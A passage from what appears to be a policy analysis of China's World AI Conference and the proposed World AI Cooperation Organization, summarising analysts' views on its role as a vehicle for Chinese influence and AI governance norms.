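Many outside analysts see WAIC as a bid for influence. Thome argued that it began as a product of domestic AI policy and became a way to promote China's vision abroad. Prominent Americans such as Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt took part in earlier years, but neither attended in 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* likewise described the 2026 conference as a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of AI development.

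Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, was more critical in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Caster argued that WAICO could make state control of information seem normal without having to replace existing institutions. Officials would meet there, receive training and set standards, then promote the same approach elsewhere. Caster accepted that China's leadership in AI governance was still more an aspiration than a fact.

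Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, doubted that WAICO was mainly a body for setting norms. Blablová thought it mostly brought together AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. On this view, China's influence would spread more through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt than through the documents. Blablová also saw a possible safety benefit, since WAICO could encourage better testing. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

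The two accounts are partly compatible, since China can gain influence by offering things other countries want. But the claim that WAICO is a project of equals is hard to accept so far, because China proposed it, hosted the signing, will house the headquarters and ratified first. Magliveras called it a project "devised and so far executed by one state". The Council's early decisions will be a better test, especially if other members manage to change something China wants.

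If CAST joins this work, it may well be through training. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars, and CAST already runs training and academic exchanges. This is a guess, because CAST has no confirmed role in the programme.
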